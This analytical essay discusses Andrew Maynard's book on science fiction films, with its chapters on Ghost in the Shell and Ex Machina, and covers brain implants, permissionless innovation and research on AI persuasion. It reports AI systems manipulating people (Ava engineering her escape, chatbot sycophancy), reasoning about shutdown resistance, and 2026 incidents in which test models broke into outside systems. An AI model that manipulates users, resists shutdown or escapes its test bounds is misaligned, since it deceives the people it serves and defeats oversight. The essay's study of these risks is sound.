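# Andrew Maynard on artificial minds in Ghost in the Shell, Ex Machina and Transcendence

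## The book and its use of films to think about technology

*Films from the Future*, published in November 2018, is a book about what science fiction films can teach people about new technology. It was written by Andrew Maynard, a physicist who works at Arizona State University. The book covers twelve films, one to a chapter. Three of the chapters concern artificial minds and people who merge with machines: chapter seven on the Japanese animation *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), chapter eight on *Ex Machina* (2014) and chapter nine on *Transcendence* (2014). Maynard wrote them four years before ChatGPT was released. They bear on the AI risk debate, which has since become a loud public argument over how likely AI is to cause severe harm, which harms matter most and what to do about them.

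Maynard's subject is risk. According to the biography in AbeBooks' *Hard Science Fiction Films that Predict Future Technology*, he had spent about twenty years working with specialists on the promise and dangers of new fields, including nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), synthetic biology (the redesign of living things) and AI. He also wrote a blog, 2020 Science, and made a YouTube series, Risk Bites. In *Designing the technological futures we aspire to*, Maynard (2025) expected to teach his film course for roughly the ninth time that autumn. His syllabus, *The Moviegoer's Guide to the Future* (2025), requires the book and has students watch its twelve films in the book's order. In March 2026 he put the book's complete text online as plain-text files that AI systems can read.

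### The plan of the book and its terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, so an AGI that only matched a competent person would not qualify. Technological convergence is the combining of separate fields, such as computing, biology and nanotechnology, into capabilities none has alone. One example is the brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Building one requires neuroscience as well as electronics. Responsible innovation is the practice of considering a technology's effects on society, with the people it affects, while engineers are still developing it. A design is much easier to change at that stage than after millions of people depend on it.

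Maynard chose the films to explore how technologies converge. In the book's first chapter, *In the Beginning*, Maynard (2018) writes that he wanted films that would together tell a story about biotechnologies, cybertechnologies and new materials, and that the really interesting things happen when technologies start to combine. He put this story ahead of the films' quality, leaving out *Blade Runner* and the first *Matrix* film because they did not fit it and including some films that critics had panned. He expects film buffs to wonder why he included *Transcendence*. He also half apologises for choosing *Inferno*, the Dan Brown thriller, both in the chapter and in a blog post from the weeks before publication, *The Honest Broker meets Dan Brown's Inferno* (2018).

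The book begins with two films about living things, *Jurassic Park* (1993) and *Never Let Me Go* (2010), which is about human clones. *Minority Report* (2002), *Limitless* (2011) and *Elysium* (2013) come next, followed by the three films about minds and machines. The book ends with *The Man in the White Suit* (1951), *Inferno* (2016), *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) and *Contact* (1997), as its subject moves from materials to climate to space.

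Chapters seven to nine belong together because each blurs the line between person and machine in a different way. Maynard uses *Ghost in the Shell*, in which machinery is added to a human being, to discuss human augmentation, the use of technology to give a body or brain abilities beyond its natural ones. *Ex Machina* features a machine made to look like a woman, and its chapter is about AI that can manipulate people. In *Transcendence*, a dying scientist's colleagues copy his mind into a computer, which is known as mind uploading, and the result grows into a superintelligence. Maynard uses this film to discuss the singularity, a supposed point at which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast and deep to predict.

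### Why films, and why inaccurate ones

Maynard's case for using films starts from how hard it is to foresee the future. He writes in *In the Beginning* that most scientists and engineers care deeply about who gets hurt, but technology is moving so fast, through a society so complicated, that it keeps getting harder to work out what could go wrong. Everyone will live with the results, so everyone has a part in thinking about them, especially the people scientists and engineers tend to overlook. This is the basic idea of responsible innovation, and it leaves the practical problem of how to get a molecular biologist and a retired bus driver to have a useful conversation about gene editing.

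Maynard uses films to think about technology, though he admits that it irritates him when directors play fast and loose with science. He thinks people who dwell on the errors miss the point, because these stories are about how human beings relate to their future, and screenwriters who need not stick to present-day reality can imagine a little of what is coming. His example is *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he watched at sixteen. HAL, the ship's computer, turns on its crew, and this set Maynard thinking about computers that might put their own survival ahead of the people who made them. That possibility is worth thinking about even if the film gets HAL's circuitry wrong.

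He also claims that films make experts and non-experts equals. Someone who failed at school can enjoy any of the twelve films as much as a Nobel laureate can, so a mixed group can discuss something that everyone has seen and is entitled to have opinions about. A story can also get past fixed ideas that would get in the way of a lecture. Maynard's one condition for all of this is that people watch "with a good dose of critical thinking".

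The claim about common ground is modest and easy to believe, though Maynard and his readers are not equals in the book itself, where he picks the films, decides what each is about and supplies the science. The claim about accuracy is true of some questions and false of others. A film can prompt people to ask whether a machine might deceive its makers, or who would own an artificial body that somebody lives in. But they cannot learn from it how likely the deception is, how soon it might come or what would cause it, and much of the AI risk debate is about those questions. The twelve films are also not evidence that Maynard's story is true, because he selected them to fit it. He does not really claim that they are, and calls them jumping-off points.

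### Thierer, the Terminator and the trouble with dark stories

Adam Thierer, then a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued in a July 2022 essay that films of this kind do real damage. He reposted the essay that September in *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022), on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He argues that writers described robots long before engineers could build them, so fiction set both the vocabulary (the word "robot" comes from a 1920 play) and the expectations. Most of that fiction was dark, he says, and it has grown darker. Journalists borrow the imagery, the public absorbs it, and legislators then turn to precautionary rules that treat an invention as dangerous until its makers prove it safe.

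On this account, society loses useful technology and the people who would have built it. Thierer borrows an example from the scientist J. Storrs Hall, who describes how career prospects in nuclear physics collapsed after public opinion turned against nuclear power. Meanwhile, duller problems, such as the safety of driverless cars or the accuracy of medical algorithms, get too little attention. He lists both *Ex Machina* and *Transcendence* as dark films. He enjoys such films, and answers yes and no when he asks whether they can help people think through ethical problems.

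The argument is weakest when it moves from cinema to law. Thierer relies heavily on what he has heard in meetings. In *Future Schlock*, an interview with the newsletter Faster, Please!, he said that hearings and policy events rarely end without a mention of *Terminator*, *Minority Report* or something similar. A Fox News opinion piece makes the same complaint and adds that President Biden watched one such film with an aide before signing his executive order on AI in October 2023. But people who already worry about a technology will naturally cite a film that everyone knows, and the fact that Biden watched a film before signing the order doesn't show that the film led him to sign it. Thierer acknowledged that science fiction's influence on AI policy "remains to be seen".

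Thierer also cited expert opinion, writing that the vast majority of experts considered talk of superintelligence wildly overplayed and saw no possibility of human-equivalent machines any time soon. A reader commented on the interview that no such consensus existed, since Stuart Russell, author of the leading AI textbook, was among those worried. The reader added that even a small chance of catastrophe would deserve attention if it were 150 years away. The reader had the stronger argument, and Thierer's confidence about timing looks much less justified in 2026 than it did in 2022.

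The point that survives is about which futures get filmed. James Pethokoukis, who conducted the interview, cited the novelist Michael Crichton, who wrote the book behind the first film Maynard discusses, as saying that a wonderful future leaves a writer without a story. Thierer agreed that studios make dark films because audiences want them. If so, films will lean towards disaster whatever the real odds are, and anyone who learns about AI from them begins with a skewed sample. Maynard's demand for critical thinking is a decent remedy in a classroom, or in a book with a physicist's commentary, but it does little for the far larger number of people who just watch the film.

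Thierer's own habits count in Maynard's favour, though. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he defends the view that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear. He ended the book by engaging with the philosopher Michael Sacasas over the "Borg Complex", Sacasas's name for the assumption that resistance to technology is futile, which comes from the cyborg villains of *Star Trek*. Thierer cites the exchange as a sign of how far science fiction shapes debate. In it, two people who disagree about technology also use a television plot to clarify their thinking about determinism, which is very close to what Maynard wants from films.

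Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies. She told Scientific American, in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work came with a Terminator. While Thierer worries that such pictures frighten people too much, Javorsky worries that they frighten people about the wrong thing. They suggest a scheming machine, whereas real AI systems, she says, have no malevolence. The institute's explainer, *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, likewise blames many sham controversies on people talking past each other.

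None of Maynard's twelve films is a *Terminator*, but HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* shows how a film can still mislead people about AI. Maynard recalls his shock, at sixteen, at the computer's "instinct for self-preservation". AI safety researchers do worry about systems that resist being switched off, but they usually explain this resistance by the system's goals rather than by instinct. A system with almost any goal will do worse at it once switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it feels no fear or hatred. The film gave Maynard the right question but a misleading account of the cause. A teacher can correct that account and keep the question, which seems to be the best that Maynard's method can do.

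The institute also still uses fiction. It runs a competition in which teams imagine futures with friendly AI, and it helps to run a scriptwriting contest for television stories about fair uses of the technology. Javorsky explains, "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine", which fits Maynard's thinking. The stories people hear may also have practical effects. Scientific American also describes research at the MIT Media Lab in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile feedback loop that led it to behave as they expected.

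Katina Michael took a much warmer view of the book in her review, Technology and Society's *Films from the Future* (2020). She began by wondering what a society could learn from dystopian stories, and was impressed that Maynard drew positive lessons even from *Minority Report*, which in her view predicted some of today's policing technology but not smartphones or social media. She liked the conversational style and the mix of peer-reviewed and journalistic sources, and recommended the book for interdisciplinary courses. Her only criticisms were that it had no pictures and too few quotations from the films.

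Michael is also a professor at Arizona State University, and her review is one reader's judgment, not a test of whether the method makes anyone think better. Two of her remarks are somewhat at odds with the method. She writes that a reader knows instinctively which technological paths are destructive, but Thierer's main complaint is that films have trained those instincts. She also says that the further she read, the more she trusted Maynard implicitly, although he had asked for critical readers.

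### Counting the films

The argument was still going in November 2026, when Chow (2026) wrote in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* that a slew of films about technology villains could harm the industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. Thierer's evidence that AI films are mostly grim was a list of well-known titles, and it is easy to choose titles that fit a conclusion. Maynard offered better evidence in May 2026. In *AI movies and dystopian/utopian futures* (2026), posted under his online name, 2020science, he explained that he had struggled to find a good database of films in which AI helps to bring about a dystopia or a utopia, so he had made one and analyzed it himself.

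The collection holds 169 feature films from around the world, released between 1927, the year of Fritz Lang's *Metropolis*, and 2026. A film qualifies if AI is a primary driver of its plot. Maynard sorts the futures they depict into eight categories rather than just good and bad. Anyone may download and reanalyse the data.

Thierer remarked in the 2022 interview that technology on screen tends to be helpful while it stays in the background, as in *Star Trek*, but becomes the villain once it moves to the front of the story. If he is right, a collection limited to films in which AI drives the plot will leave out many of the helpful machines and look darker than science fiction as a whole. Counting films equally also gives an obscure film the same weight as a blockbuster.

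*Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) uses a smaller sample of nine films, each with at least 200,000 votes on the film database IMDb. It connects the dystopian and cyberpunk classics of live-action cinema with pessimistic ideas about technology. The nine popular films are a better guide than the 169 to what the public has watched, but a worse guide to what filmmakers have imagined. Neither sample shows what audiences came to believe afterwards, which would require asking them.

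## Ghost in the Shell: augmented people and who controls them

*Ghost in the Shell*, directed by Mamoru Oshii, is about a security agent who has almost no natural body left. Maynard discusses the film in his 2018 essay *The 1995 Anime "Ghost in the Shell" Is More Relevant than Ever*, which he wrote to go with the book. He says it raises doubts about whether augmentation makes a person less human, whether someone could hack a brain that a machine can write to, and who controls a body that depends on other people's parts. His real-life examples support some of these worries much better than others.

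### The Major and the Puppet Master

Major Motoko Kusanagi works for Section 9, a government security agency. Her brain is apparently her only organic part. Most people in her world have hardware around their brains that connects them to the internet, and hackers can get in through that connection. One hacker, the Puppet Master, breaks into people's "ghosts", the film's word for what makes a person who they are. SlashFilm's *Ghost In The Shell Ending Explained* describes one victim, a garbage man who remembers a family that never existed.

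The Puppet Master turns out to be an AI. According to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Ghost in the Shell* (2013), a rival agency called Section 6 created it for illegal work, including ghost-hacking. Maynard's essay attributes it to US security services and calls it "2051", though its name in the film is Project 2501. These differences don't affect his argument. The AI says it became self-aware while wandering the networks. It enters an artificial body, asks Section 9 for asylum and later proposes a merger with Kusanagi, who agrees. She wakes in a child-sized body. According to the Scraps from the Loft summary, *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*, she says she is now a combination of the two.

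### Whether augmentation makes a person less human

Kusanagi wonders whether her artificial parts make her less human, or worth less, and whether her sense of self is an illusion produced by her programming. Maynard doesn't answer these questions, but he says developers are already running into such questions, and mentions Oscar Pistorius and Steve Mann.

Pistorius, a South African sprinter, lost both lower legs as a baby. In 2012 he became the first runner to compete in the Olympics on two prosthetic legs. Maynard writes that Pistorius was barred from the previous Games, in Beijing, over fears of an unfair advantage, which isn't quite right. The sport's governing body banned him in January 2008, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban that May, and he then missed the qualifying time. The dispute was about fair competition, and an official could believe that the prosthetic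 legs made Pistorius too fast without thinking him any less of a person.

Mann, a Canadian researcher who wears a computerised eyepiece, said that staff at a McDonald's in Paris tried to pull it off his head in July 2012. The company denied any physical altercation. This comes closer to Kusanagi's worry because it concerns how strangers treat someone who looks altered. But the eyepiece contained a camera, so the staff may have objected to a customer filming them. Maynard calls the assault only alleged, and one disputed incident is weak evidence.

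Tong (2019), a scholar of the film, gives a better example in *Dis/Corporatization*. Vanilla Chamu, a Japanese woman, had more than thirty cosmetic procedures to look like a French doll. A television show introduced her in 2013 as a "cyborg", although she had wanted to be "a living doll". Tong contrasts her with Neil Harbisson, who has an implanted antenna that turns colour into sound and who happily calls himself a cyborg. Augmentation can evidently lower a person's standing, but how far depends partly on who gets to describe them.

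None of this settles whether Kusanagi is still the same person. Tony Prescott, who works on robot memory at Sheffield Robotics, found an answer in the 1995 film when he reviewed the 2017 remake in *Ghost in the Shell thrills but ducks the philosophical questions* (The Conversation). In the original, he argues, people are individuals only because of their memories, and the human mind is essentially information. The remake's Major says instead that what we do defines us, which Prescott considers unfaithful to the original. If the original is right, Kusanagi can replace every limb and remain herself, so the worry about her artificial body mostly goes away. Hackers become a much greater worry, because anyone who rewrote her memories would be changing who she is.

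The film doesn't hold to this view consistently, though. When Kusanagi lists what makes up an individual, she includes a face, a voice and the hand you see when you wake, as well as childhood memories and feelings about the future. The garbage man is also hard to reconcile with the view. If his memories were all there was to him, the man with the invented family would be a new person, and it would be hard to say what that person had lost. Viewers pity him because they think he is the same man and that somebody has done something terrible to him.

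Tong's more basic objection is that the film confuses memory with data. She cites an experiment by the psychologist Robert Epstein, who had a student draw a dollar bill from memory and then again with a bill to copy. The drawing from memory is always much poorer in such tests. Epstein concludes that people do not store a picture and retrieve it, and that remembering is more like trying to relive an experience. Tong infers that erasing or implanting memories, as hackers do in the film, rests on a false assumption about brains. Her argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone will soon implant memories of a fictitious family in a stranger, but less reason to feel safe. A patchy memory can still be tampered with, and an attacker who could disturb someone's mood or perception would not need to touch their memories.

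### Neuralink and the hackable brain

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces. He took the idea of a "neural lace", a mesh that links brain and computer, from Iain M. Banks's science fiction. He wrote on Twitter that creating one was "the thing that really matters for humanity to achieve symbiosis with machines". Musk has long argued that people will need such a link to keep up with AI.

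Maynard neither endorsed nor attacked that goal, and he thought it far from clear that Neuralink would succeed. He was concerned about a side effect, arguing that connections that can both read from and write to the brain will probably attract brain-hackers. He wrote that advances in optogenetics, a technique that makes nerve cells respond to light, might one day allow wireless networks of minds and machines. He predicted only that someone might fit a person with an internet-connected implant of this kind, and that someone else might try to hack it.

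We can't judge whether this is likely from Maynard's cases of Pistorius, Mann and Campos (a man with a heart implant), but better evidence was available. In 2008 a team that included the computer scientists Kevin Fu and Tadayoshi Kohno showed in a laboratory that they could change an implanted defibrillator's settings by radio. Prescott noted in 2017 that brain implants could already ease some symptoms of Parkinson's disease and depression, and that researchers had remotely controlled the behaviour of several animal species through implanted stimulators. Brain implants and a working attack on a medical implant therefore both existed before Maynard wrote, though there was no publicly known attack on a patient's brain implant.

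Neuralink has since begun human trials. In March 2021, *An Examination of Prospective Uses and Future Directions of Neuralink* (Fiani, Reardon and colleagues, 2021) reported that the company had conducted no clinical trials. The first person to receive its implant, Noland Arbaugh, was moving a cursor by thought in early 2024, and the company said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists an active trial for controlling a computer and a robotic arm, another for decoding words, and an upcoming one for restoring sight. All three are for people with severe impairments.

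钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's prospects, describes a July 2026 video in which a participant uses the implant to drive an electric wheelchair forwards, backwards and round corners. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the system in the speech trial produces the words in the patient's voice from before the illness. Moran (2026) writes in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* that people are using implants to communicate at home, at speeds approaching natural conversation.

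For these uses the implant only reads brain signals, so a hacker could not use it to give anyone false childhood memories. But a hacker could still do serious harm. Someone who broke into the link between an implant and a wheelchair could steer the user into traffic, and someone who broke into a speech decoder could make a patient appear to say things they never thought, in a voice their family would recognise. Maynard's essay ties the danger to devices that write as well as read, which is too narrow.

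Companies are also developing implants that write signals into the brain. An implant that restores sight has to do this, and Neuralink has already tried one in a blind cat. In November 2026 the company also received a US patent on an interface made of living neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read signals from the cells, and light would send signals to them. This is close to what Maynard had in mind when he mentioned optogenetics, although a patent doesn't show that the design works in a person.

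Hackers are much less prominent in the paper Maynard wrote about Neuralink's technology a year after his essay. In *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces*, Maynard and Scragg (2019) list eighteen "orphan risks", which a developer can easily overlook. They leave out cyber security because established methods exist for managing it, and by "bad actors" they mean unethical enterprises. When they mapped the risks facing Neuralink's technology, the densest group involved companies and the bodies that govern them. They call the exercise subjective and say it can be seen as favouring the enterprise. Their focus on companies still looks like a sensible correction to the essay, because a patient has to deal with the manufacturer every day but may never be hacked.

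### Who owns the parts

Hugo Campos has an implanted defibrillator that can shock his heart back into rhythm. Maynard writes that in 2015 Campos discovered he had no legal access to the device that kept him alive. The manufacturer could read the data the device collected about his heart, but Campos could not, and US copyright law restricted bypassing the digital locks. That October, the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption that lets patients try to access data from their own implants, though it does not require manufacturers to help.

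Campos's case is Maynard's strongest, because his life depended on an implanted defibrillator and other people decided what he could know about it. But the dispute was over access to its data, and nobody was threatening to take the device back.

Kusanagi's employer could do that. She says that she and her partner, Batou, have the right to resign if they return their artificial bodies and the memories those bodies hold. In Tong's reading, the state in effect owns her body and she could never afford to maintain it herself, so resigning would be "a kind of literal termination". Tong calls her position indentured servitude. Senses of Cinema's *Kokaku Kidotai (Ghost in the Shell, Japan 1995, 83 mins)* likewise describes the security police as owning the pair's ghosts as well as their shells.

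Tong's reading supports Maynard's worry and makes it more specific, because upkeep seems to matter more than legal ownership. Even if the government gave Kusanagi her body outright, she would still need Section 9's technicians the next time something failed. Maynard asks in the essay what autonomy she has when she malfunctions or needs an upgrade, and he and Scragg later warned about manufacturers that keep ownership of brain implants or make their upkeep depend on a subscription. People with retinal implants have already faced a similar problem, though nobody planned to control them. Second Sight, an American company, made the implants for more than 350 blind people. It ran out of money in 2020, and its users had nobody to repair or upgrade them.

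The comparison with Kusanagi is limited because her owner is also her employer and uses her body for dangerous security work, while Neuralink's participants are volunteers with a medical need. Arbaugh says on the company's site that he found work through the implant. Maynard and Scragg see promise for treating Parkinson's disease and epilepsy and for better control of prosthetics, and they consider how slowing the technology down could harm future patients. But someone who relies on an implant for their livelihood can't easily give it up, so the company gains power over its users as the product improves.

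Chapter seven also deals with people who would rather modify their bodies themselves. Maynard introduces one of his podcast readings from the chapter as being about "DIY body hacking". Kusanagi's escape is a version of this, since Batou puts her surviving brain into a black-market body that Section 9 doesn't own. Harbisson, who regards his own body as a sculpture, shows that a person can augment themselves on their own terms. It is hard to see how someone could do that with an implant that needs a surgeon to insert it and a company's software to interpret its signals.

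Healthy customers would face the same dependence with less reason to accept it. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* describes enhancement as a medium- to long-term goal of Neuralink and its competitor Synchron, and discusses inequality and the standardisation of thought among its dangers. According to Vance in *The Merge*, Musk thinks Arbaugh's implant points towards a future in which people and machines become one. Somebody would own the machine parts of the people in that future.

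### An AI that asks for asylum

The Puppet Master is government property as well, and Section 6 sends agents to take it back. Maynard describes it as a self-aware entity in search of meaning and purpose, but his essay does not consider whether Section 9 should grant it asylum. Prescott's account of the film supports the AI's case, because if a mind is information and memory makes the self, something that began as a program could still be a person.

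That only shows that the Puppet Master could be a person. The officials who hear its request have very little evidence that it is one, because Section 6 built it for espionage, it has an obvious motive for wanting protection, and it could make the same speech without being aware of anything. To rule on asylum, they would need other evidence, such as how the program works or what it does when it has nothing to gain, and nobody in the film has time to look for any before the snipers arrive.

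## Ex Machina: innovation without permission and machines that manipulate

Ava, the machine in *Ex Machina*, gets a lonely visitor to open the doors rather than appealing to officials for asylum. In his eighth chapter, Maynard draws two arguments from her story, one about inventors who answer to nobody and one about machines that learn to manipulate people. The first is still largely a policy debate, but researchers have now run large experiments relevant to the second.

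Nathan, the founder of a search engine company, has secretly built a robot named Ava by himself at a mountain retreat, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ex Machina* entry places in Alaska. Caleb, a young programmer at the company, wins a week's stay there and learns he is there to judge whether Ava has a mind. In their interviews she convinces him that she likes him and that Nathan can't be trusted, and he rigs the locks to free her. Nathan then explains that he picked Caleb on purpose, and that the real test was whether Ava could use him to escape. Ava and another robot stab Nathan, and Ava escapes by helicopter, leaving Caleb locked inside the house.

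### Nathan and permissionless innovation

Thierer's idea of permissionless innovation is about where the law should start. In a draft on AI governance for the Technology Liberation Front, he describes a choice between the red light of the precautionary principle and the green light of permissionless innovation, with many hybrids in between. In a policy paper excerpted in The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, he and two colleagues recommend the green light for AI "unless a compelling case can be made" that an invention will bring serious harm. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the inventor.

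Maynard uses Nathan to show what can go wrong under such a rule. Nathan has money, talent and privacy, and nobody can refuse him anything. Booker Horror's *EX MACHINA (2014, Director Alex Garland)* compares him to the scientists of the Frankenstein films and says he makes his androids "partly just to see what happens". Maynard's alternative is responsible innovation, which stops well short of a ban. For Nathan, that would have meant involving other people while Ava was still a design, including some who would have to live with machines like her. Maynard has since returned to the theme in his newsletter, Future of Being Human. He opens *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation* by asking what could possibly go wrong as people prise "the guardrails of responsibility" off AI.

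Thierer replies that precaution also harms people. In *Permissionless Innovation* he argues that if governments make policy around worst cases, the best cases will never come about. These losses are easy to overlook, because nobody can point to the patient who would have lived if someone had been free to invent a treatment. His favourite evidence is the internet. According to the venture capital firm a16z's summary of his argument, Americans built on it without waiting for clearance and created enormously valuable companies, while other regions regulated first and did not create such companies. The comparison is loose, since American founders also had far more venture capital and a huge single market. But the basic point is right, and anyone who wants a precautionary default for AI should estimate what would be lost through the delay.

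Part of the disagreement is over what precaution means. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* introduces a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who complain that advocates of permissionless innovation present precaution as "tantamount to luddism". Rosner and Bakir define precaution as considering possible harms and acting before anyone is fully certain. A government could do that by funding safety research or requiring companies to report accidents, without making inventors ask permission.

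Nathan's story exposes a weak point in Thierer's scheme. People can deal with problems as they appear only if somebody sees them, and nobody can make a compelling case against a machine they have never heard of. The outside world has no chance to learn about Ava until she is already in the helicopter. The story can't settle the wider debate, though, because one fictional disaster can't show how often unsupervised inventors cause real ones or how many good inventions a stricter rule would have prevented.

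That is an objection to secrecy more than to building without permission, and Thierer could accept much of it. A duty to disclose dangerous projects would leave developers free to pursue them. Maynard's remedy also has a gap, because developers have to practise responsible innovation for it to work, and Nathan is the kind of man who wouldn't. Somebody would have to compel him, which brings back Thierer's question about the drawbacks of compulsion.

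### From predictable weaknesses to a working manipulator

The manipulation argument starts from the premise that people have predictable weaknesses. A system that learns from people can find and use those weaknesses without being conscious or superintelligent.

Maynard draws on Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners who have only ever seen shadows on a wall take them for the real world. Ava, who has spent her whole existence in a few rooms, is the obvious prisoner, but the allegory fits Caleb at least as well. He sees her through glass, with a face that Nathan based on Caleb's taste in pornography, and from a handful of cues he infers a frightened young woman who is fond of him. He may be partly right, but he has no way to check what she actually thinks or feels, and Ava has learned which cues move him.

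There is good evidence that people have predictable weaknesses, with the large qualification that most attempts to exploit them fail. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, cites experiments in which people found smoothly worded statements more believable even when they knew better, and even after a warning. He also cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who collected evidence that most propaganda and advertising fails.

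Real chatbots now illustrate the learning step. Developers train them partly on human ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. Maynard describes 2024 research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that this training systematically produces sycophancy, meaning that models tell users what they want to hear. The human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The Tyee's *AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Behaviour* (2026) reports that models affirm users' actions 50 per cent more than other people do, even when those actions could cause harm. This can happen without any engineer intending to exploit users' vanity. But vanity is a weakness that nearly everyone has, whereas Nathan used a file of private information to design a face for one man.

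The same research supports Maynard's claim that a machine needs neither consciousness nor superintelligence to manipulate people, which is the part of his argument that has held up best since 2018. The models that flatter people are ordinary commercial chatbots, and the explanation for their flattery is the same whether or not they experience anything.

### Getting people to act

Caleb changes his mind and sabotages his employer's security system, but until recently most research on AI persuasion measured only opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did. They recruited 14,779 British adults and assigned each of them one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Some participants talked to an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign, and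 a control group discussed a neutral topic with one. The conversations took about seven minutes on average. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form.

The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. These are big effects for seven minutes of text, comparable to or larger than those in many experiments with face-to-face canvassing. The conversation also raised donations, by a modest eight pence in the first study.

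The details fit Maynard's argument less neatly than the headline numbers do. The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies in the second study, and all worked about equally well, raising signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. If the models had been succeeding by finding the right weakness, the choice of strategy should have mattered more. The conditions that changed opinions most also did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models were mostly getting sympathisers to do something they were already inclined to do.

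That sounds quite like Caleb, who is uneasy about Nathan before Ava asks anything of him. The experiment's main limitation also has a parallel in the film. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk to a machine, and they suspect that the hardest part of using AI this way is getting people to engage at all. Most people can leave the chat whenever they like, but Nathan flies Caleb to a house where he has nothing else to do.

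The study also didn't measure manipulation specifically. A count of signatures can't show whether a model got someone to sign a petition about child poverty by giving them good reasons, which respects their judgment, or by manipulating them, which bypasses it. The researchers had told the models to persuade, so the study doesn't show what a model would do unprompted.

Hackenburg's earlier work, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested political opinions, again in Britain, and also measured how long the influence lasted. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a static message, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 per cent. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. Maynard opens his 2026 paper with this study and describes it as showing that AI messages beat human-written ones, but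 the static messages in this comparison also came from AI, so the figures show the advantage of conversation. He also calls the result short-term, which slightly understates how long the effect lasted.

Anna Gausen works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) described tests of deception in which 16,000 people played games that gave them an incentive to keep information from their conversation partner if it was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting this information. Gausen also reported that, in longer studies of companionship, people came to seek more of an AI's company while enjoying it less. Such companionship is closer to Ava's method than a petition is, because Ava relies mostly on Caleb's attachment to her.

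This evidence doesn't make manipulation a dependable way for a machine to escape. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with those of the people responsible for it) could reliably escape this way, and suggests that other defences deserve more effort. A 20-point increase in petition signing still leaves most people's behaviour unchanged, and Ava needed a particular man to do a particular thing. A system that talks to millions of people at once doesn't need to persuade any particular one of them. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* identifies the main danger as scale, speed and coordination, which are hard to convey in a story with two men in a house.

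### Trust without deceit

Maynard's thinking has moved away from Ava. In his 2026 paper, he excludes deliberate manipulation and asks how a chatbot that is really trying to help could still get past people's defences. He builds on the theory of epistemic vigilance, which holds that as people take in what they hear, they check it for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation, self-interest or signs that the speaker doesn't know enough about the subject.

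A chatbot gives them little to catch. It writes fluently, seems friendly and has no commission to earn. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals", honest because the system really has them. In a person, fluency about a hard subject usually takes knowledge, and patience with a stranger takes some effort, so both are evidence about the speaker. But a language model produces them easily whether its answer is right or wrong, so in its case they are evidence of very little.

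He also speculates that clever users may be more at risk, because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice problems and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Caleb, a skilled programmer who knows from the first day that Ava is a machine, would be an example. But Maynard says nobody has tested the idea, and experience could just as well make such users harder to fool. He predicts that people will be more careful once they are warned that an AI may be misleading them. Nathan suggests to Caleb that Ava is only pretending to like him, but only after Caleb has reprogrammed the doors.

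*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) disputes the idea that people let down their defences. It argues that vigilance is always running and can't be switched off, and that the problem is what people check for. A reader who thinks science is a matter of technical vocabulary will trust jargon, which a chatbot can produce without limit. The two accounts agree about fluency, and Maynard also thinks that vigilance runs all the time, so they differ less than the word "bypass" in his subtitle suggests. Their practical advice differs somewhat, because if the fault lies in what readers take as a mark of good science, teachers can work on it now without waiting for developers to build less charming machines.

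### Ava's escape and the break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI models got out of test environments. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

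The resemblance to *Ex Machina* is strongest in how the people behaved. Nathan trusts his locks much as the testers trusted their simulation. In both cases the people outside had no say in an experiment that could reach them, which responsible innovation is supposed to prevent. The companies were large and had safety staff, so this can evidently happen without a lone genius like Nathan.

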